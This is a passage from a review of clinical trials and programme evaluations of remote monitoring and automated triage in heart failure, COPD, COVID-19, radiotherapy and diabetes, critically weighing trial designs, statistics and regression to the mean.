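Patients in the intervention group often received no treatment after an alert. Only 31% of first alerts led to the diuretic course within 14 days, and 64% of patients with alerts had taken it within six months. The American College of Cardiology also reports that 80 deaths or heart failure events in this group followed a high-risk alert. In 83% of those cases, the patient had not received the course within 14 days.

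Butler and colleagues suggest that their approach may have been "overly conservative". Tariq Ahmad and Andrew Sauer write in an editorial published with the trial that "alerts are not treatment". They argue that researchers should regard the whole path from alert to action as the intervention. Future trials would then specify in advance how quickly staff must respond, what share of alerts they should act on within 48 to 72 hours, and how to record their reasons for not acting.

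A commentary in Sensible Medicine notes that Butler and colleagues spent about 1,900 words of their paper discussing why the trial had failed. It argues that the reasons do not matter, because the idea was good, a randomised trial tested it, and patients did no better. On this view, hospitals should not buy the implants for this purpose.

The editorial's explanation has some support but leaves much unexplained. If the 133 events and the 80 that followed an alert cover the same period, no alert preceded the other 53, so responding to alerts could not have prevented them. Even if staff had treated all 66 patients whose alerts were not followed by a prompt course of treatment, they would have had to prevent 40 of those 66 events just to bring the intervention group down to the control group's 93. Chance can explain why the intervention group did worse, but unused alerts cannot, because they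 should leave the two groups with similar results.

The nurses' most common reasons for not treating patients were a recent change in heart failure medication and another medical condition that complicated the case. If the medication had recently changed, somebody had probably noticed the problem already, so the alert added little and a faster response would have helped little. If another illness had raised the score, extra diuretics might have been the wrong treatment.

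Events seem to have been less common after alerts that led to a prompt course of diuretics, but this can't show that the diuretics worked. About 31% of first alerts led to a prompt course, while only 17% of the events that followed an alert came after a prompt course. If the diuretics made no difference, and the later alerts resembled the first ones, the two percentages should be about the same. However, the nurses excluded patients with other illnesses and recent changes in medication, who were probably more likely to end up in hospital anyway.

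ALLEVIATE-HF tested the score and the response as a package, so its results do not show which failed. Sensible Medicine's reading is the right one for a clinic deciding whether to buy the system, because the clinic would be buying the same package. The editorial is more useful to someone designing the next trial. A later trial could show a benefit if nurses treated most alerts within a few days, but ALLEVIATE-HF provides no evidence that it would.

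### Earlier trials of implanted sensors

The same dispute arose over alerts from a single sensor. Medtronic's OptiVol feature, available in some of its pacemakers and defibrillators, raises an alert when the electrical resistance of the chest falls past a threshold. Mutirangura and colleagues describe an encouraging early study of 33 patients in which resistance began to fall an average of 15 days before symptoms appeared.

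DOT-HF (van Veldhuisen et al., 2011) tested the alerts in 335 patients. In one group, the implant sounded an audible alarm and doctors could see its readings. In the other, the alarm was off and the readings were hidden. Patients with the alarm had more heart failure admissions (hazard ratio 1.79, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 2.95) and no fewer deaths. They also made 250 outpatient visits, compared with 84 in the other group.

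A likely explanation for that result is that the alarm brought many patients to doctors, who then admitted some of them as a precaution. Patients ignoring the alerts cannot explain it, because they clearly responded. DOT-HF tested the alert itself and left much of the response to each doctor's judgement.

In OptiLink HF, which Böhm and colleagues published in 2016, the implant had no audible alarm and sent its alerts to doctors, who had a protocol for contacting and treating the patient. Among 1,002 patients followed for about two years, 45.0% of the alert group died or had a cardiovascular admission, compared with 48.1% of the control group (hazard ratio 0.87, 0.72 to 1.04). A modest benefit is possible, and the researchers pointed to the difficulty of getting doctors and patients to follow the protocol. As in ALLEVIATE-HF, the alert and the response were tested together, so their separate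 effects cannot be estimated.

In the randomised trial IN-TIME, daily automatic monitoring of implants led to fewer deaths from any cause, according to *Evaluation of real-world application of cardiac implantable electronic device-based multi-sensor algorithm*. Clinicians can therefore reduce deaths by acting on implant data, although alerts from implants have failed in other trials. The implants sent several kinds of measurement, so the result does not show which of them helped.

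Trials of pressure sensors provide better evidence that changing medication in response to sensor readings can prevent admissions. Mutirangura and colleagues describe CHAMPION, in which 550 patients received CardioMEMS, the pressure sensor in the artery to the lungs. Patients whose clinicians used the daily pressures to guide treatment had 28% fewer heart failure admissions over six months than those given standard care.

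Trials of pressure sensors have had mixed results. GUIDE-HF enrolled 1,000 patients, some with milder disease, and was disrupted by the pandemic. An analysis of its pre-pandemic data found a barely significant reduction in deaths and heart failure events (p = 0.049). LAPTOP-HF, which used a sensor in the heart itself, stopped early after enrolling 486 patients because too many had complications from the implant procedure. It found no significant reduction in its combined outcome.

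CHAMPION is good evidence that treating fluid retention early can help, but weaker evidence for a fixed four-day course of diuretics. Clinicians using CardioMEMS measure pressure directly, can see every reading and can adjust several drugs until the pressure falls into a target range. The nurses in ALLEVIATE-HF had a score that could rise because of an irregular heartbeat or a week of inactivity, and they could offer only one treatment.

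### LINK-HF2

In LINK-HF, Stehlik and colleagues' chest patch gave an alert before 76% of heart failure admissions. They then planned a randomised trial, LINK-HF2. Patients in this trial wore the patch for 90 days after a heart failure admission at US veterans' hospitals.

In the intervention group, the patch's software alerted the patients' clinicians. MedPath's *Continuous Wearable Monitoring Analytics to Improve Outcomes in Heart Failure*, which reproduces the trial's registry entry, describes instructions for responding to each alert. Clinicians could change the patient's medication, arrange a clinic appointment or send the patient to an emergency department. Control patients also wore the patch, but the software generated no alerts for them. LINK-HF2 therefore also tested the algorithm and the response together.

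The researchers enrolled 176 veterans between April 2021 and 2024, short of the 240 they had planned. The primary outcome was the rate of heart failure admissions within 90 days, and patients also completed the questionnaire that ALLEVIATE-HF used. ClinicalTrials.gov posted the results on 28 April 2026, according to Syfrah's copy of the record.

Whichever group had more admissions, 176 patients are too few to settle whether the alerts work. If there were 88 patients in each group and 20% of the control patients entered hospital for heart failure within 90 days, alerts would have to cut that share to about 6% for the trial to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Few treatments of any kind have that large an effect.

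Stehlik and colleagues had hoped that treatment would prevent at most half of the admissions that the software predicted. With a sensitivity of 76%, that would reduce admissions by only 38%. Under the same assumptions, LINK-HF2 had about a 28% chance of detecting an effect of that size. For example, if 18 control patients and 12 intervention patients had been admitted, the relative risk would be 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 1.30, which includes both a very large benefit and a moderate harm.

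The trial's designers described it as a feasibility study and did not expect a definitive answer. It would provide information for planning a larger trial, such as how many patients trigger an alert, how long they wear the patch and how often clinicians respond. The control group is also useful for measuring accuracy. Nobody acted on its data, so researchers could run the software on the stored readings and check how well it predicts admissions, without treatment prompted by alerts affecting the result.

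### A leg sensor and other devices worn or kept at home

A newer trial, HF-TRACK, tested a home device that requires even less effort from patients because it measures the volume of their legs automatically. Cleland (2026) discussed the results in *Heartfelt Edema Monitor Improves HF Outcomes, May Provide Durable Benefit* after presenting them at a US heart failure conference in October. The 186 British patients had all been in hospital for heart failure within the past year, took diuretics every day and had a history of swollen legs.

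Patients with the device had nine events and those without it had 19, a hazard ratio of 0.47 (p = 0.0524). When the researchers counted only each patient's first event, the numbers were seven and 13 (p = 0.12). Neither result meets the usual standard of p below 0.05, although the conference presentation described the reduction as significant. The researchers reported 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the 95% intervals most trials use.

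There were only 28 events, so the true effect could be far smaller than a halving. The result is promising enough to justify a larger trial, and further research is under way. The trial tested the sensor together with any care its readings prompted, so it does not show how much of any benefit came from detecting swelling.

The order of treatment also makes the results harder to interpret. The researchers assigned 95 patients to the device first and 91 to the control condition first. Cleland suggested that the benefit might last for about 30 days after monitoring. If so, it would carry over into a later control period and make the device look less effective than it is. But events became less frequent over time in both groups, which could also be because more time had passed since the patients' last admission.

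The 2025 meta-analysis *Efficacy of wearable devices detecting pulmonary congestion in heart failure* found a large average benefit from devices of this general type. The 487 patients whose care was guided by a wearable had 254 heart failure admissions, compared with 451 among the 471 patients who received standard care (pooled relative risk 0.59, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.87). Mortality was also lower, at 12.4% compared with 16.8%.

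The mortality figures come from only two studies, and one, BMAD, did not assign patients randomly. Its monitored patients may have been healthier or had more attentive clinics, so the pooled result is weaker evidence than a randomised trial of the same size.

### HeartLogic

HeartLogic, the index that detected 70% of heart failure events in MultiSENSE, has been in use for years without a completed randomised trial of whether its alerts improve outcomes. *Multiple Cardiac Sensors for the Management of Heart Failure (MANAGE-HF)*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, was supposed to provide one. Clinicians would receive alerts for every patient in the first phase, and patients would be randomised to have alerts on or off in the second.

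In *Multiple cArdiac seNsors for mAnaGEment of Heart Failure (MANAGE-HF)*, Hernandez, Albert and colleagues (2022) reported the trial's first phase, which examined how clinicians responded to alerts and had no control group. The registry record was later marked completed with 200 patients, about the number in that phase alone, so the randomised phase apparently never took place.

Clinicians in MANAGE-HF responded much more actively than those in ALLEVIATE-HF. The Hospitalist's *Heart Failure Diagnostic Alerts to Prompt Pharmacist Evaluation and Medication Optimization* reports that they increased treatment in 74% of 585 alert cases among 191 patients. The system repeated its alert each week while the index stayed high, producing 3,290 weekly alerts, or between five and six per case. Clinicians increased treatment after 54% of these weekly alerts. Boston Scientific, which makes HeartLogic,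 adds on its *MANAGE-HF* page that diuretics made up 89% of the medications increased within a week of an alert.

This shows that clinics can treat patients after most alerts when a trial gives them a guide and asks them to follow it. But a higher treatment rate is not necessarily better. *Impact and safety of remote monitoring of heart failure patients* reports that clinicians in a French cohort changed treatment after fewer than half of the alerts. When they left treatment unchanged, it was mostly because the patient seemed stable or was already improving.

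Boston Scientific also says that the index returned to normal sooner in patients whose clinicians increased treatment early. But clinicians chose whom to treat, and they may have picked patients with obvious fluid retention, which diuretics clear quickly. Patients with a chest infection could have had a high index for longer regardless of treatment. Telling these explanations apart would have required a control group.

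#### NOTIFY-HF

NOTIFY-HF, a pilot trial at Liverpool Hospital in Australia, sent HeartLogic results to the patients themselves. Its entry in the Australian and New Zealand trial registry, *Feasibility of push notifications in the management of heart failure* (ANZCTR, 2023), describes weekly phone messages colour-coded like traffic lights. Patients with a normal index received an encouraging green message. Those with a high index answered questions about symptoms. If they had none, they received an amber message reminding them to take their medication and explaining which symptoms to look out for. If they had symptoms, a red message told them to see a doctor within 48 hours.

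The control patients received no messages, but the specialist who looked after their implant still received an alert when the index was high and could phone the patient or change their medication. Because both groups had the HeartLogic algorithm, NOTIFY-HF tested only whether messages to patients add anything to alerts that already reach a doctor.

The traffic-light system also loses some of the lead time that an early warning provides. An implant can detect a problem before the patient feels anything, but the messages sent patients to a doctor only once they had symptoms. This may prevent unnecessary visits of the kind seen in DOT-HF.

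The trial mainly tested whether patients used the app without help, whether they found it acceptable and whether a high index returned to normal. Heart failure admissions, which matter more to patients than a lower index, were only a secondary outcome. The team presented early findings from this pilot study at a European cardiology congress in August 2025 (ESC, *Early results from a pilot RCT of a HeartLogic-driven mHealth pathway (NOTIFY-HF)*, 2025).

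#### Trials under way

The Danish trial DANLOGIC-HF should provide the first large test of HeartLogic. It plans to enrol 1,428 patients and finish in December 2027, according to BiotechHunter's *Danish Pragmatic Randomized Trial to Evaluate the Effect of HeartLogic-Guided Management*. Staff will follow the same guide when responding to every alert, so the trial, like ALLEVIATE-HF, tests the algorithm and the response together. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Danish Pragmatic Randomized Trial to Evaluate the Effect of HeartLogic-guided Management* lists few entry requirements. Adults qualify if they have a suitable implant and already use remote monitoring, so the patients should resemble those in ordinary clinics.

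The HERO trial will compare management guided by HeartLogic with traditional follow-up in person. According to Syfrah, the planned size is 578 patients, and the main outcome is death, an unscheduled heart failure admission or a decline in quality of life within 12 months. The groups will differ in how they see their doctors as well as in whether anyone receives alerts, so if the HeartLogic group does better, the alerts may not be the reason. According to TrialX's copy of the HERO record, no randomised trial has yet established a benefit from managing patients based on these alerts.

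A smaller planned trial, REMOTI-HF, comes closer to isolating the effect of the alerts. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Remote Monitoring to Identify Worsening Heart Failure* describes a trial of 270 patients whose implants have either HeartLogic or a similar algorithm, TriageHF. The researchers will activate the algorithm in only one group and try to conceal which group each patient is in. Any benefit will still depend on how clinicians respond to the alerts.

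Health systems have had to judge the cost of these algorithms without such results. *Economic Evaluations of Algorithm-Enabled Remote Monitoring of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Daghash and Sagoo, 2026) reviewed ten economic evaluations. Several reached favourable conclusions, but often by assuming that monitoring reduces admissions or shortens hospital stays. Few gave details of the number of alerts or the accuracy of the algorithm. After ALLEVIATE-HF, evaluations that assume fewer admissions need to support this with evidence from the particular device and response pathway.

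### Software that recommends medication

In AIM-POWER, software recommended treatment at regular intervals rather than only after a patient got worse. The trial involved people whose hearts pump out less blood than normal with each beat. Several drugs prolong life in this form of heart failure, but fewer than one in three patients with it in the United States receive the treatment that guidelines recommend. Doctors usually start the drugs at low doses and increase them over months while checking blood pressure and heart rate, and many patients never reach the full doses.

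In *Digital Platform to Optimize Guideline-Directed Heart Failure Therapy*, DeVore, Majmudar and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 122 patients at 21 US sites to use software that recommends medication changes or to receive usual care for 90 days. Patients in the software group measured their weight daily and their blood pressure and heart rate twice a day. The software used these readings to make recommendations every two weeks, and the patient's clinicians decided whether to follow them.

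The primary outcome was a score from 0 to 8 for how closely a patient's medication matched the guidelines. The average score at the start was 3.8. It rose by 1.72 points in the software group and by 0.44 in the usual-care group, a statistically significant difference. Clinicians and patients knew who had the software, but this is less likely to bias the reporting of prescriptions than of symptoms.

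AIM-POWER tested the combined effect of the recommendations, the readings and clinicians' decisions. It did not test triage, because every patient in the software group received a fortnightly review even if their readings were normal. The design avoided two difficulties in ALLEVIATE-HF, because the software did not have to identify a coming crisis and clinicians had a specific change to consider at each review.

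The trial was too small and too short to show whether patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital. The drugs have reduced deaths in other trials, so better prescribing probably helps if patients tolerate the higher doses and keep taking them. No comparable evidence supports giving a short course of extra diuretics after an alert.

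## Trials of automated triage in lung disease, COVID-19, cancer and diabetes

Alerts in the heart failure trials often led to no treatment, or to a treatment that no trial had shown to work. Other illnesses have different warning signs and respond to different treatments, so automated triage might work better for them.

### Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), most often caused by smoking, permanently narrows the airways. More than 400 million people have it, according to the systematic review *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation*. Exacerbations, in which breathlessness and cough suddenly get worse, cause most hospital admissions for the disease. Many can be treated at home with steroid tablets and antibiotics, so an early warning could be useful.

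In the CHROMED trial, Walker, Pompilio and colleagues tested alerts from an automated breathing test (*Telemonitoring of lung function in COPD*). They randomly assigned 312 patients with COPD in five European countries to monitoring or usual care for nine months. All were at least 60, with another chronic condition and an exacerbation in the past year. Each day, monitored patients breathed normally into a device that measured how their airways responded to small pressure waves. The software raised an alert when any of three measures worsened by a statistically significant amount over ten days. A subgroup of 37 patients with heart failure also measured their blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and oxygen saturation.

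A study nurse phoned the patient an average of 1.4 days after an alert. Walker and colleagues did not prescribe a standard treatment because medical practice differed too much between the countries, so the nurse and local doctors decided what to do. About a third of alerts led to a change of treatment or a face-to-face visit.

Monitored patients went an average of 224 days before their first hospital admission and the others 254 days, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.34). Quality of life was the same in both groups. The trial was less likely to detect a difference than planned, because Walker and colleagues expected 40% of patients to be admitted and only about 28% were.

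An alert came in the two weeks before 38 of the roughly 79 admissions in the monitored group (48%). Random alerts at the same rate would have preceded about a quarter of them, so the software did better than chance. But staff treated the patient before only 21 of the 79. These counts leave out any admissions that treatment prevented, so they may understate how well the alerts worked.

Walker and colleagues found more encouraging results among patients admitted to hospital at least once. Monitored patients in this subgroup were less than half as likely to be readmitted. The published version, *Telemonitoring in Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease (CHROMED)* (2018), labels this analysis exploratory. The analysis compares only 45 monitored patients with 41 controls, and monitoring may have changed who was admitted. The median stay was one day for monitored patients and four days for controls.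 Early treatment could explain the shorter stays, but so could doctors admitting milder cases after an alert.

The monitored group as a whole also spent fewer days in hospital, 359 compared with 669. That comparison does not depend on who was admitted, but a few very long stays can make up much of such a total. Two of the researchers founded the company that makes the breathing device.

Most other COPD trials have also been disappointing. In a trial of 256 patients reported in the American College of Physicians' I.M. Matters (2013), symptom scores triggered alerts. Monitored patients spent an average of 9.5 days in hospital for COPD over a year, compared with 8.8 days for the others, and their quality of life was no better. In a crossover trial by Chatwin (2016), patients with chronic lung disease had about twice as many admissions in six months with monitoring as without it (0.63 compared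 with 0.32). *The Role of Digital Tools in the Timely Diagnosis and Prevention* describes a trial of 229 patients that found no benefit, and suggests that oversensitive alerts may have sent some patients to hospital unnecessarily.

A small Taiwanese trial did find that telemonitoring reduced COPD readmissions. *Effectiveness of Telemonitoring in Patients with Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease in Taiwan* followed 106 patients, aged 80 on average, for six months after a hospital stay. The hazard ratio was 0.42, with a wide confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.92. The early heart failure trials were also small and reported large effects that later trials often failed to repeat.

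Recent research uses statistics and machine learning to predict COPD exacerbations. *Short-term prediction of COPD exacerbations based on wearable vital sign monitoring* (Tilquin, Le Liepvre and colleagues, 2026) tests a statistical score on stored data from 220 patients monitored at home. *Development of an artificial intelligence prediction model for moderate-to-severe COPD exacerbations* (Vásquez-Andrade, Alcaraz-Serrano and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to collect sensor data and build a model from them. Neither tests whether acting on the predictions helps patients. CHROMED's alerts already gave some warning, and even a more accurate score would need a better response to go with it.

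### COVID Watch

Early in the pandemic, most people with COVID-19 stayed at home, but some deteriorated suddenly about a week into the illness. The University of Pennsylvania's health system set up COVID Watch, which sent patients at home automated texts twice a day for two weeks.

*Patient and clinician perspectives of a remote monitoring program for COVID-19* describes triage based on two questions. The first asked whether the patient felt better, the same or worse than 12 hours earlier. The second, sent only to patients who replied "worse", asked whether breathing was harder than usual. A "yes" alerted a team of clinicians, on duty day and night, who aimed to phone within an hour. Patients could also text "worse" at any time to reach the team.

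*Comparative Effectiveness of an Automated Text Messaging Service for Monitoring COVID-19* (Delgado, Morgan and colleagues, 2021) compared 3,488 patients who enrolled between March and November 2020 with 4,377 eligible patients who received usual care. About 14% of those who answered any messages triggered an alert, and nurses responded in an average of 24 minutes. Two to four staff could oversee more than 1,000 patients at a time.

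Within 30 days, three COVID Watch patients and 12 usual-care patients died. Delgado and colleagues adjusted for differences in age, illness, income and other recorded characteristics, and estimated an odds ratio for death of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.72), or about 1.8 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

COVID Watch patients went to emergency departments and were admitted to hospital more often than usual-care patients, which would look like harm in an evaluation that counted only admissions. But they reached an emergency department 1.9 days sooner on average. Among patients who received dexamethasone, a steroid that reduces deaths from severe COVID-19, those in COVID Watch got it three days earlier. Six of the 12 usual-care deaths happened outside hospital, compared with none of the COVID Watch deaths.

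Patients chose whether to enrol, or clinicians chose for them, so the groups may have differed in unrecorded ways. Several recorded differences, such as higher rates of diabetes and hypertension, would have made deaths more likely in the COVID Watch group. Delgado and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor would have to change the odds of enrolling 1.8-fold to overturn the result.

Timing could also have favoured COVID Watch. Patients joined an average of 1.8 days after their test, but the researchers counted deaths from the day of the test. Someone who became gravely ill before enrolling may therefore have been counted as a usual-care patient. This probably explains little of the difference, because usual-care patients tended to reach emergency departments later. But there were only 15 deaths in all, so counting even a few patients in the wrong group would affect the comparison.

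#### Adding an oximeter

The team then ran a randomised trial of home oximetry, in which patients measure their oxygen saturation with a finger clip. Some people with COVID-19 have dangerously low oxygen without feeling breathless, so an oximeter might detect cases that the text messages miss. Between November 2020 and February 2021, the researchers assigned 2,097 patients to COVID Watch alone or COVID Watch with an oximeter. In the oximeter group, clinicians also phoned patients whose saturation fell below 90%, or dropped by more than three points to below 95%.

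The main analysis covered the 1,217 patients with a positive test. Over 30 days, those with an oximeter spent an average of 29.4 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 29.5 for those without one (difference −0.1, 95% confidence interval −0.4 to 0.2). Five patients with an oximeter and three without one died. Patients with an oximeter averaged 3.3 phone calls with the health system, compared with 2.4 for those without one.

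The first study compared monitoring with no monitoring, while the second compared monitoring with and without an oximeter, according to PCORI, a US research institute that helped fund both. The oximetry result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the lower death rate in the first study. The researchers thought it unethical to leave patients unmonitored, so no randomised trial has tested whether COVID Watch itself saved lives.

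The oximetry trial isolates the value of one extra measurement, since the same clinicians were ready to respond in both groups. It suggests that asking about breathlessness twice a day already found most of the patients who needed help. The average patient without an oximeter lost only half a day to hospital or death, so there was little room for improvement. Eight deaths are too few to judge an effect on survival.

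### Extra visits during radiotherapy

Between 10% and 20% of people who have outpatient radiotherapy need an emergency visit or unplanned admission during treatment, for reasons such as dehydration, infection and pain. In SHIELD-RT, a trial at Duke University's cancer centre, a machine-learning model selected the patients who might receive extra clinic visits.

*System for High-Intensity Evaluation During Radiation Therapy (SHIELD-RT)* (Hong, Eclov and colleagues, 2020) tested the use of predicted risk to select patients for visits. Patients took no measurements at home, so the trial did not test alerts from home readings. A model estimated each patient's risk once, at the start of treatment, from their medical record and treatment plan. It classed 361 of 963 courses of radiotherapy in the first half of 2019 as high risk, meaning a predicted risk of at least 10%.

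The main comparison covered 311 of these courses. Patients in the control group saw a clinician once a week as usual, and the researchers withheld the model's result. Patients in the other group had a second weekly visit with a doctor, nurse or other clinician, who examined them and treated their symptoms. Patients with the extra visit needed acute care in 12.3% of courses, compared with 22.3% in the control group (relative risk 0.56, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.92).

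This trial is the clearest randomised evidence among these four illnesses that acting on a risk score can help patients. But it took place at one centre, and patients and staff knew who had the extra visits. The estimate is based on about 54 courses with an acute visit, so the true reduction may be much smaller than 44%.

The published percentages correspond to 51 acute visits in the control group and 25 in the other group. Medicare, the US public insurer, lists reasons for acute care that good outpatient treatment might prevent. The control group had 18 visits for those reasons, and the other group had 5. The other group also had fewer visits for unlisted reasons (20, compared with 33), so the list may be too narrow, or chance may have exaggerated the benefit.

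Every patient in SHIELD-RT's main comparison had a high score, so the trial does not show that the model selects patients better than their doctors would. Low-risk patients needed acute care in only 2.7% of courses, which helps to show why selection matters. If a second weekly visit reduced their risk by the same proportion as it did for high-risk patients, about one in 100 would avoid an acute visit, compared with ten in 100 high-risk patients.

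Hong, Eclov and colleagues (2022) report in *Implementation of machine learning in the clinic* that patients attended 444 of 557 planned extra visits (80%). Each visit took a median of five minutes of a clinician's time. Staff spent about six and a half hours a week running the model because they had to extract and check much of the data by hand. Over the trial, this probably took more hours than the visits did.

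Natesan, Eisenstein and colleagues later estimated in *Health Care Cost Reductions with Machine Learning-Directed Evaluations during Radiation Therapy* that medical costs averaged $1,494 per course with the extra visits and $3,110 without them. The visits themselves cost $155 per course.

Researchers have since tested the model's accuracy on more than 22,000 past courses at two other centres. Wu's *Machine Learning Holds Promise for Predicting Acute Care Risk* reports AUCs of 0.756 and 0.770, lower than the 0.851 at Duke. Extra visits might still help patients at those centres, but nobody has tried them there.

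### Ranking patients by their glucose data

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they must take it and adjust the dose to keep blood glucose in a safe range. Many wear a sensor under the skin that measures glucose every few minutes. Clinics traditionally review the data at quarterly appointments, but a child's insulin needs can change within weeks.

Stanford's pediatric diabetes clinic uses software called TIDE to decide whose data staff should look at first. According to *A Quantitative Framework for Evaluating the Performance* (Kurtzig, Addala and colleagues, 2026), TIDE flags patients whose glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for less than 65% of the week, or whose time in that range fell by more than 15 percentage points from the week before. It also flags patients who spent too long with low glucose or whose sensor data were mostly missing.

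Diabetes educators, health professionals trained to teach and support people with diabetes, review the flagged patients and send advice through the clinic's messaging system. According to *Insulin dose adjustment policy for certified diabetes care and education specialists*, they may change insulin doses by up to 10–20% or one unit. The reviews are weekly in the first year after diagnosis.

*Equitable implementation of a precision digital health program for glucose management* (Prahalad, Scheinker and colleagues, 2024) reports on 4T Study 1, which followed 133 young people who joined the programme soon after diagnosis. The researchers measured HbA1c, which reflects average blood glucose over about three months. Lower values reduce the risk of later blood vessel damage. A year after diagnosis, average HbA1c was 6.58%, compared with 7.68% in patients the clinic had diagnosed between 2014 and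 2016.

That is a large difference, but the design cannot show how much of it came from the ranking, because other changes in care could also have lowered HbA1c. The programme set a stricter glucose target and gave nearly everyone a sensor within a month of diagnosis, whereas only 2% of the earlier patients had one that soon. Half of its patients started using an insulin pump within a year, compared with a third of the earlier group.

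Only 61 of the 133 had an HbA1c test at around 12 months. Prahalad and colleagues note that groups who tend to have higher HbA1c were overrepresented among those tested, which would make the programme look worse. Sensor data, which were available for nearly everyone, suggest a smaller improvement over the pilot study that preceded 4T Study 1. The difference was 0.61 percentage points by HbA1c test (7.19% compared with 6.58%) and 0.14 points when estimated from sensor data (7.25% compared with 7.11%).

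The study's planned primary outcome, the rise in HbA1c between months 4 and 12, also differed less between groups than the headline figures did. HbA1c rose by 1.44 points in the programme and 1.60 in the earlier patients, and the programme's result was not clearly different from the pilot's.

The best evidence about TIDE itself concerns workload. Kurtzig and colleagues cite educators' own estimates that weekly review time fell from 3.2 to 1.3 minutes per patient. To learn whether the ranking improves glucose control, researchers would have to compare it with another way of choosing which patients to review, using the same sensors, targets and educators.

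### Does a ready treatment explain the results?

The programmes differed in what staff could do for a flagged patient:

| | Comparison | Response to a flagged patient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHROMED | Randomised | Nurse's call, no set treatment | No delay in first admission |
| COVID Watch | Adjusted, not randomised | Prompt call, then emergency care if needed | Fewer deaths |
| COVID Watch with oximeter | Randomised | Same in both groups | No gain in days alive and out of hospital |
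| SHIELD-RT | Randomised | Second clinic visit each week | Less acute care |
| 4T Study 1 | Earlier patients | Insulin change under an agreed policy | Lower HbA1c |

The three programmes with positive results all had a specific, useful response ready, and CHROMED did not. The oximetry trial does not test this explanation, because both groups had equal access to the response. SHIELD-RT had a further advantage because every flagged patient was due a visit whether or not they felt ill, so nobody had to decide whether an alert was real. Patients attended 80% of these visits, whereas only a third of CHROMED's alerts led to a change in treatment or a face-to-face visit.

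This pattern comes from a few studies, none of which tested it. The studies differ in illness, patients and outcomes, and it is easy to find a feature that separates successes from failures once the results are known. Two of the three positive results also come from nonrandomized studies.

The heart failure trials fit the pattern only partly. ALLEVIATE-HF had a diuretic course prescribed in advance and still found no benefit, although most patients did not receive the diuretic promptly. ACCOMPLISH tested the pattern more directly by randomly assigning patients to a team that could prescribe or one that could not. Neither group did better than usual care.

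## Evaluations of programmes in use

Hospitals and companies that already run remote monitoring often evaluate it without randomising patients. They compare patients with themselves before monitoring, or with similar people who did not take part. Several have reported larger reductions in hospital admissions than most randomised trials have found.

The University of Michigan's health system gives patients a tablet and a kit of devices, and nurses watch the readings seven days a week. *Impact of a Large-Scale Remote Patient Monitoring Program on Hospitalization Reduction* (Margosian, Crossley and colleagues, 2025) compared hospital admissions in the six months before and after 1,139 enrolments. The average fell 59%, from 1.38 to 0.57. The study had no outside funding, but several of the researchers work in the service that runs the programme.

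### Patients who join after a bad spell

About 74% of the patients enrolled immediately after a hospital stay, according to the university's own account of the study (Gavin, *To keep high risk patients out of hospitals, at-home monitoring shows promise*). These patients therefore had at least one admission in the "before" period, but not necessarily in the "after" period.

Regression to the mean means that people selected during an unusually bad period tend to do better in the next one, with or without an intervention. Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 10% chance of entering hospital in any month. In June, 100 of them do, and a programme that has no effect enrols those 100 on 1 July. About 10 of them would be expected to enter hospital in July, a fall of about 90% that the programme did not cause.

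| | Admissions among the 100 patients |
|---|---|
| January to May | 50 |
| June | 100 |
| July to December, in the programme | 60 |

The patients' admissions fell by 60%, from 150 in the six months before they enrolled to 60 in the six months after, although no patient's risk changed.

The same reasoning applies to the Michigan figures. If 74% of enrolments followed an admission, those admissions account for 0.74 of the 1.38 and leave 0.64. The later figure of 0.57 is only about 11% lower. This calculation is rough, partly because the 74% comes from a larger set of 1,809 enrolments. It may also understate the programme's effect. People who have just left hospital are at high risk of going back, so these patients might have had more than 0.57 admissions each without the nurses' help. The study had no comparison group that could show whether they would have.

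Margosian and colleagues estimate that the programme saved more than $12 million, at $14,500 per admission, but this assumes that monitoring caused the whole fall in admissions. If monitoring prevented only the 0.07 admissions per enrolment left after the correction, the saving would be about $1.1 million. The programme cost about that much in one year, and the enrolments took place over nearly two years.

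Two other choices probably made the result look better. The researchers left out patients who died within six months or stayed in the programme for less than a week, and some of those patients were probably among the sickest. They also counted only admissions to Michigan's own hospitals, so a patient admitted elsewhere counted as staying at home.

### A comparison group with the same sensor

A comparison group recruited in the same way controls for regression to the mean, because both groups should improve equally without the intervention. The BMAD study, reported in *Impact of a Novel Wearable Sensor on Heart Failure Rehospitalization* (Boehmer, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), had such a group. All its patients had a recent heart failure event and had left hospital within the previous ten days. Each wore, for up to 90 days, a sensor that uses radio waves to estimate how much fluid is in the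 chest.

Neither the 245 patients in the control group nor their doctors saw the data. The 249 patients in the other group and their doctors could see it, and the doctors received an alert when the fluid level crossed a threshold. The study therefore had a withheld-alert control, but patients were not randomised. The group with alerts had a 38% lower rate of heart failure admissions (hazard ratio 0.62, p = 0.03). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.96, so the true benefit could be very small. The American College of Cardiology's *BMAD Trial* (2023) gives the absolute reduction as 7 percentage points.

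The researchers used the control group's data to set the alert threshold, so that group started first, although recruitment to the two groups overlapped. Anything that changed in the meantime, such as wider use of a new drug, could therefore look like an effect of the sensor. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Benefits of Microcor in Ambulatory Decompensated Heart Failure* lists the alert group as a separate study to assess how investigators engaged with the data.

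According to MDedge's *Wearable fluid sensor lowers risk of HF rehospitalizations* (2023), only 168 patients in the control group and 176 in the alert group were available for evaluation at 90 days, mostly because others had withdrawn. The losses were similar in size, but the people who left may have differed between the groups. Patients with alerts rated their health 12 points higher on the Kansas City questionnaire, a large difference, but they knew their doctors were watching the data, which could have affected their answers.

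Zoll, which makes the sensor, paid for the study. The cardiologist Biykem Bozkurt told MDedge that the device required "a lot of clinical time and effort" and called for a larger, randomised study. ALLEVIATE-HF used the same kind of control group but randomised its patients, and it found no benefit, though it tested a different sensor and a different response. BMAD is a good reason to run a randomised trial of this sensor, but it is weak evidence that one would find a 38% reduction.

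### Who enrols and who keeps going

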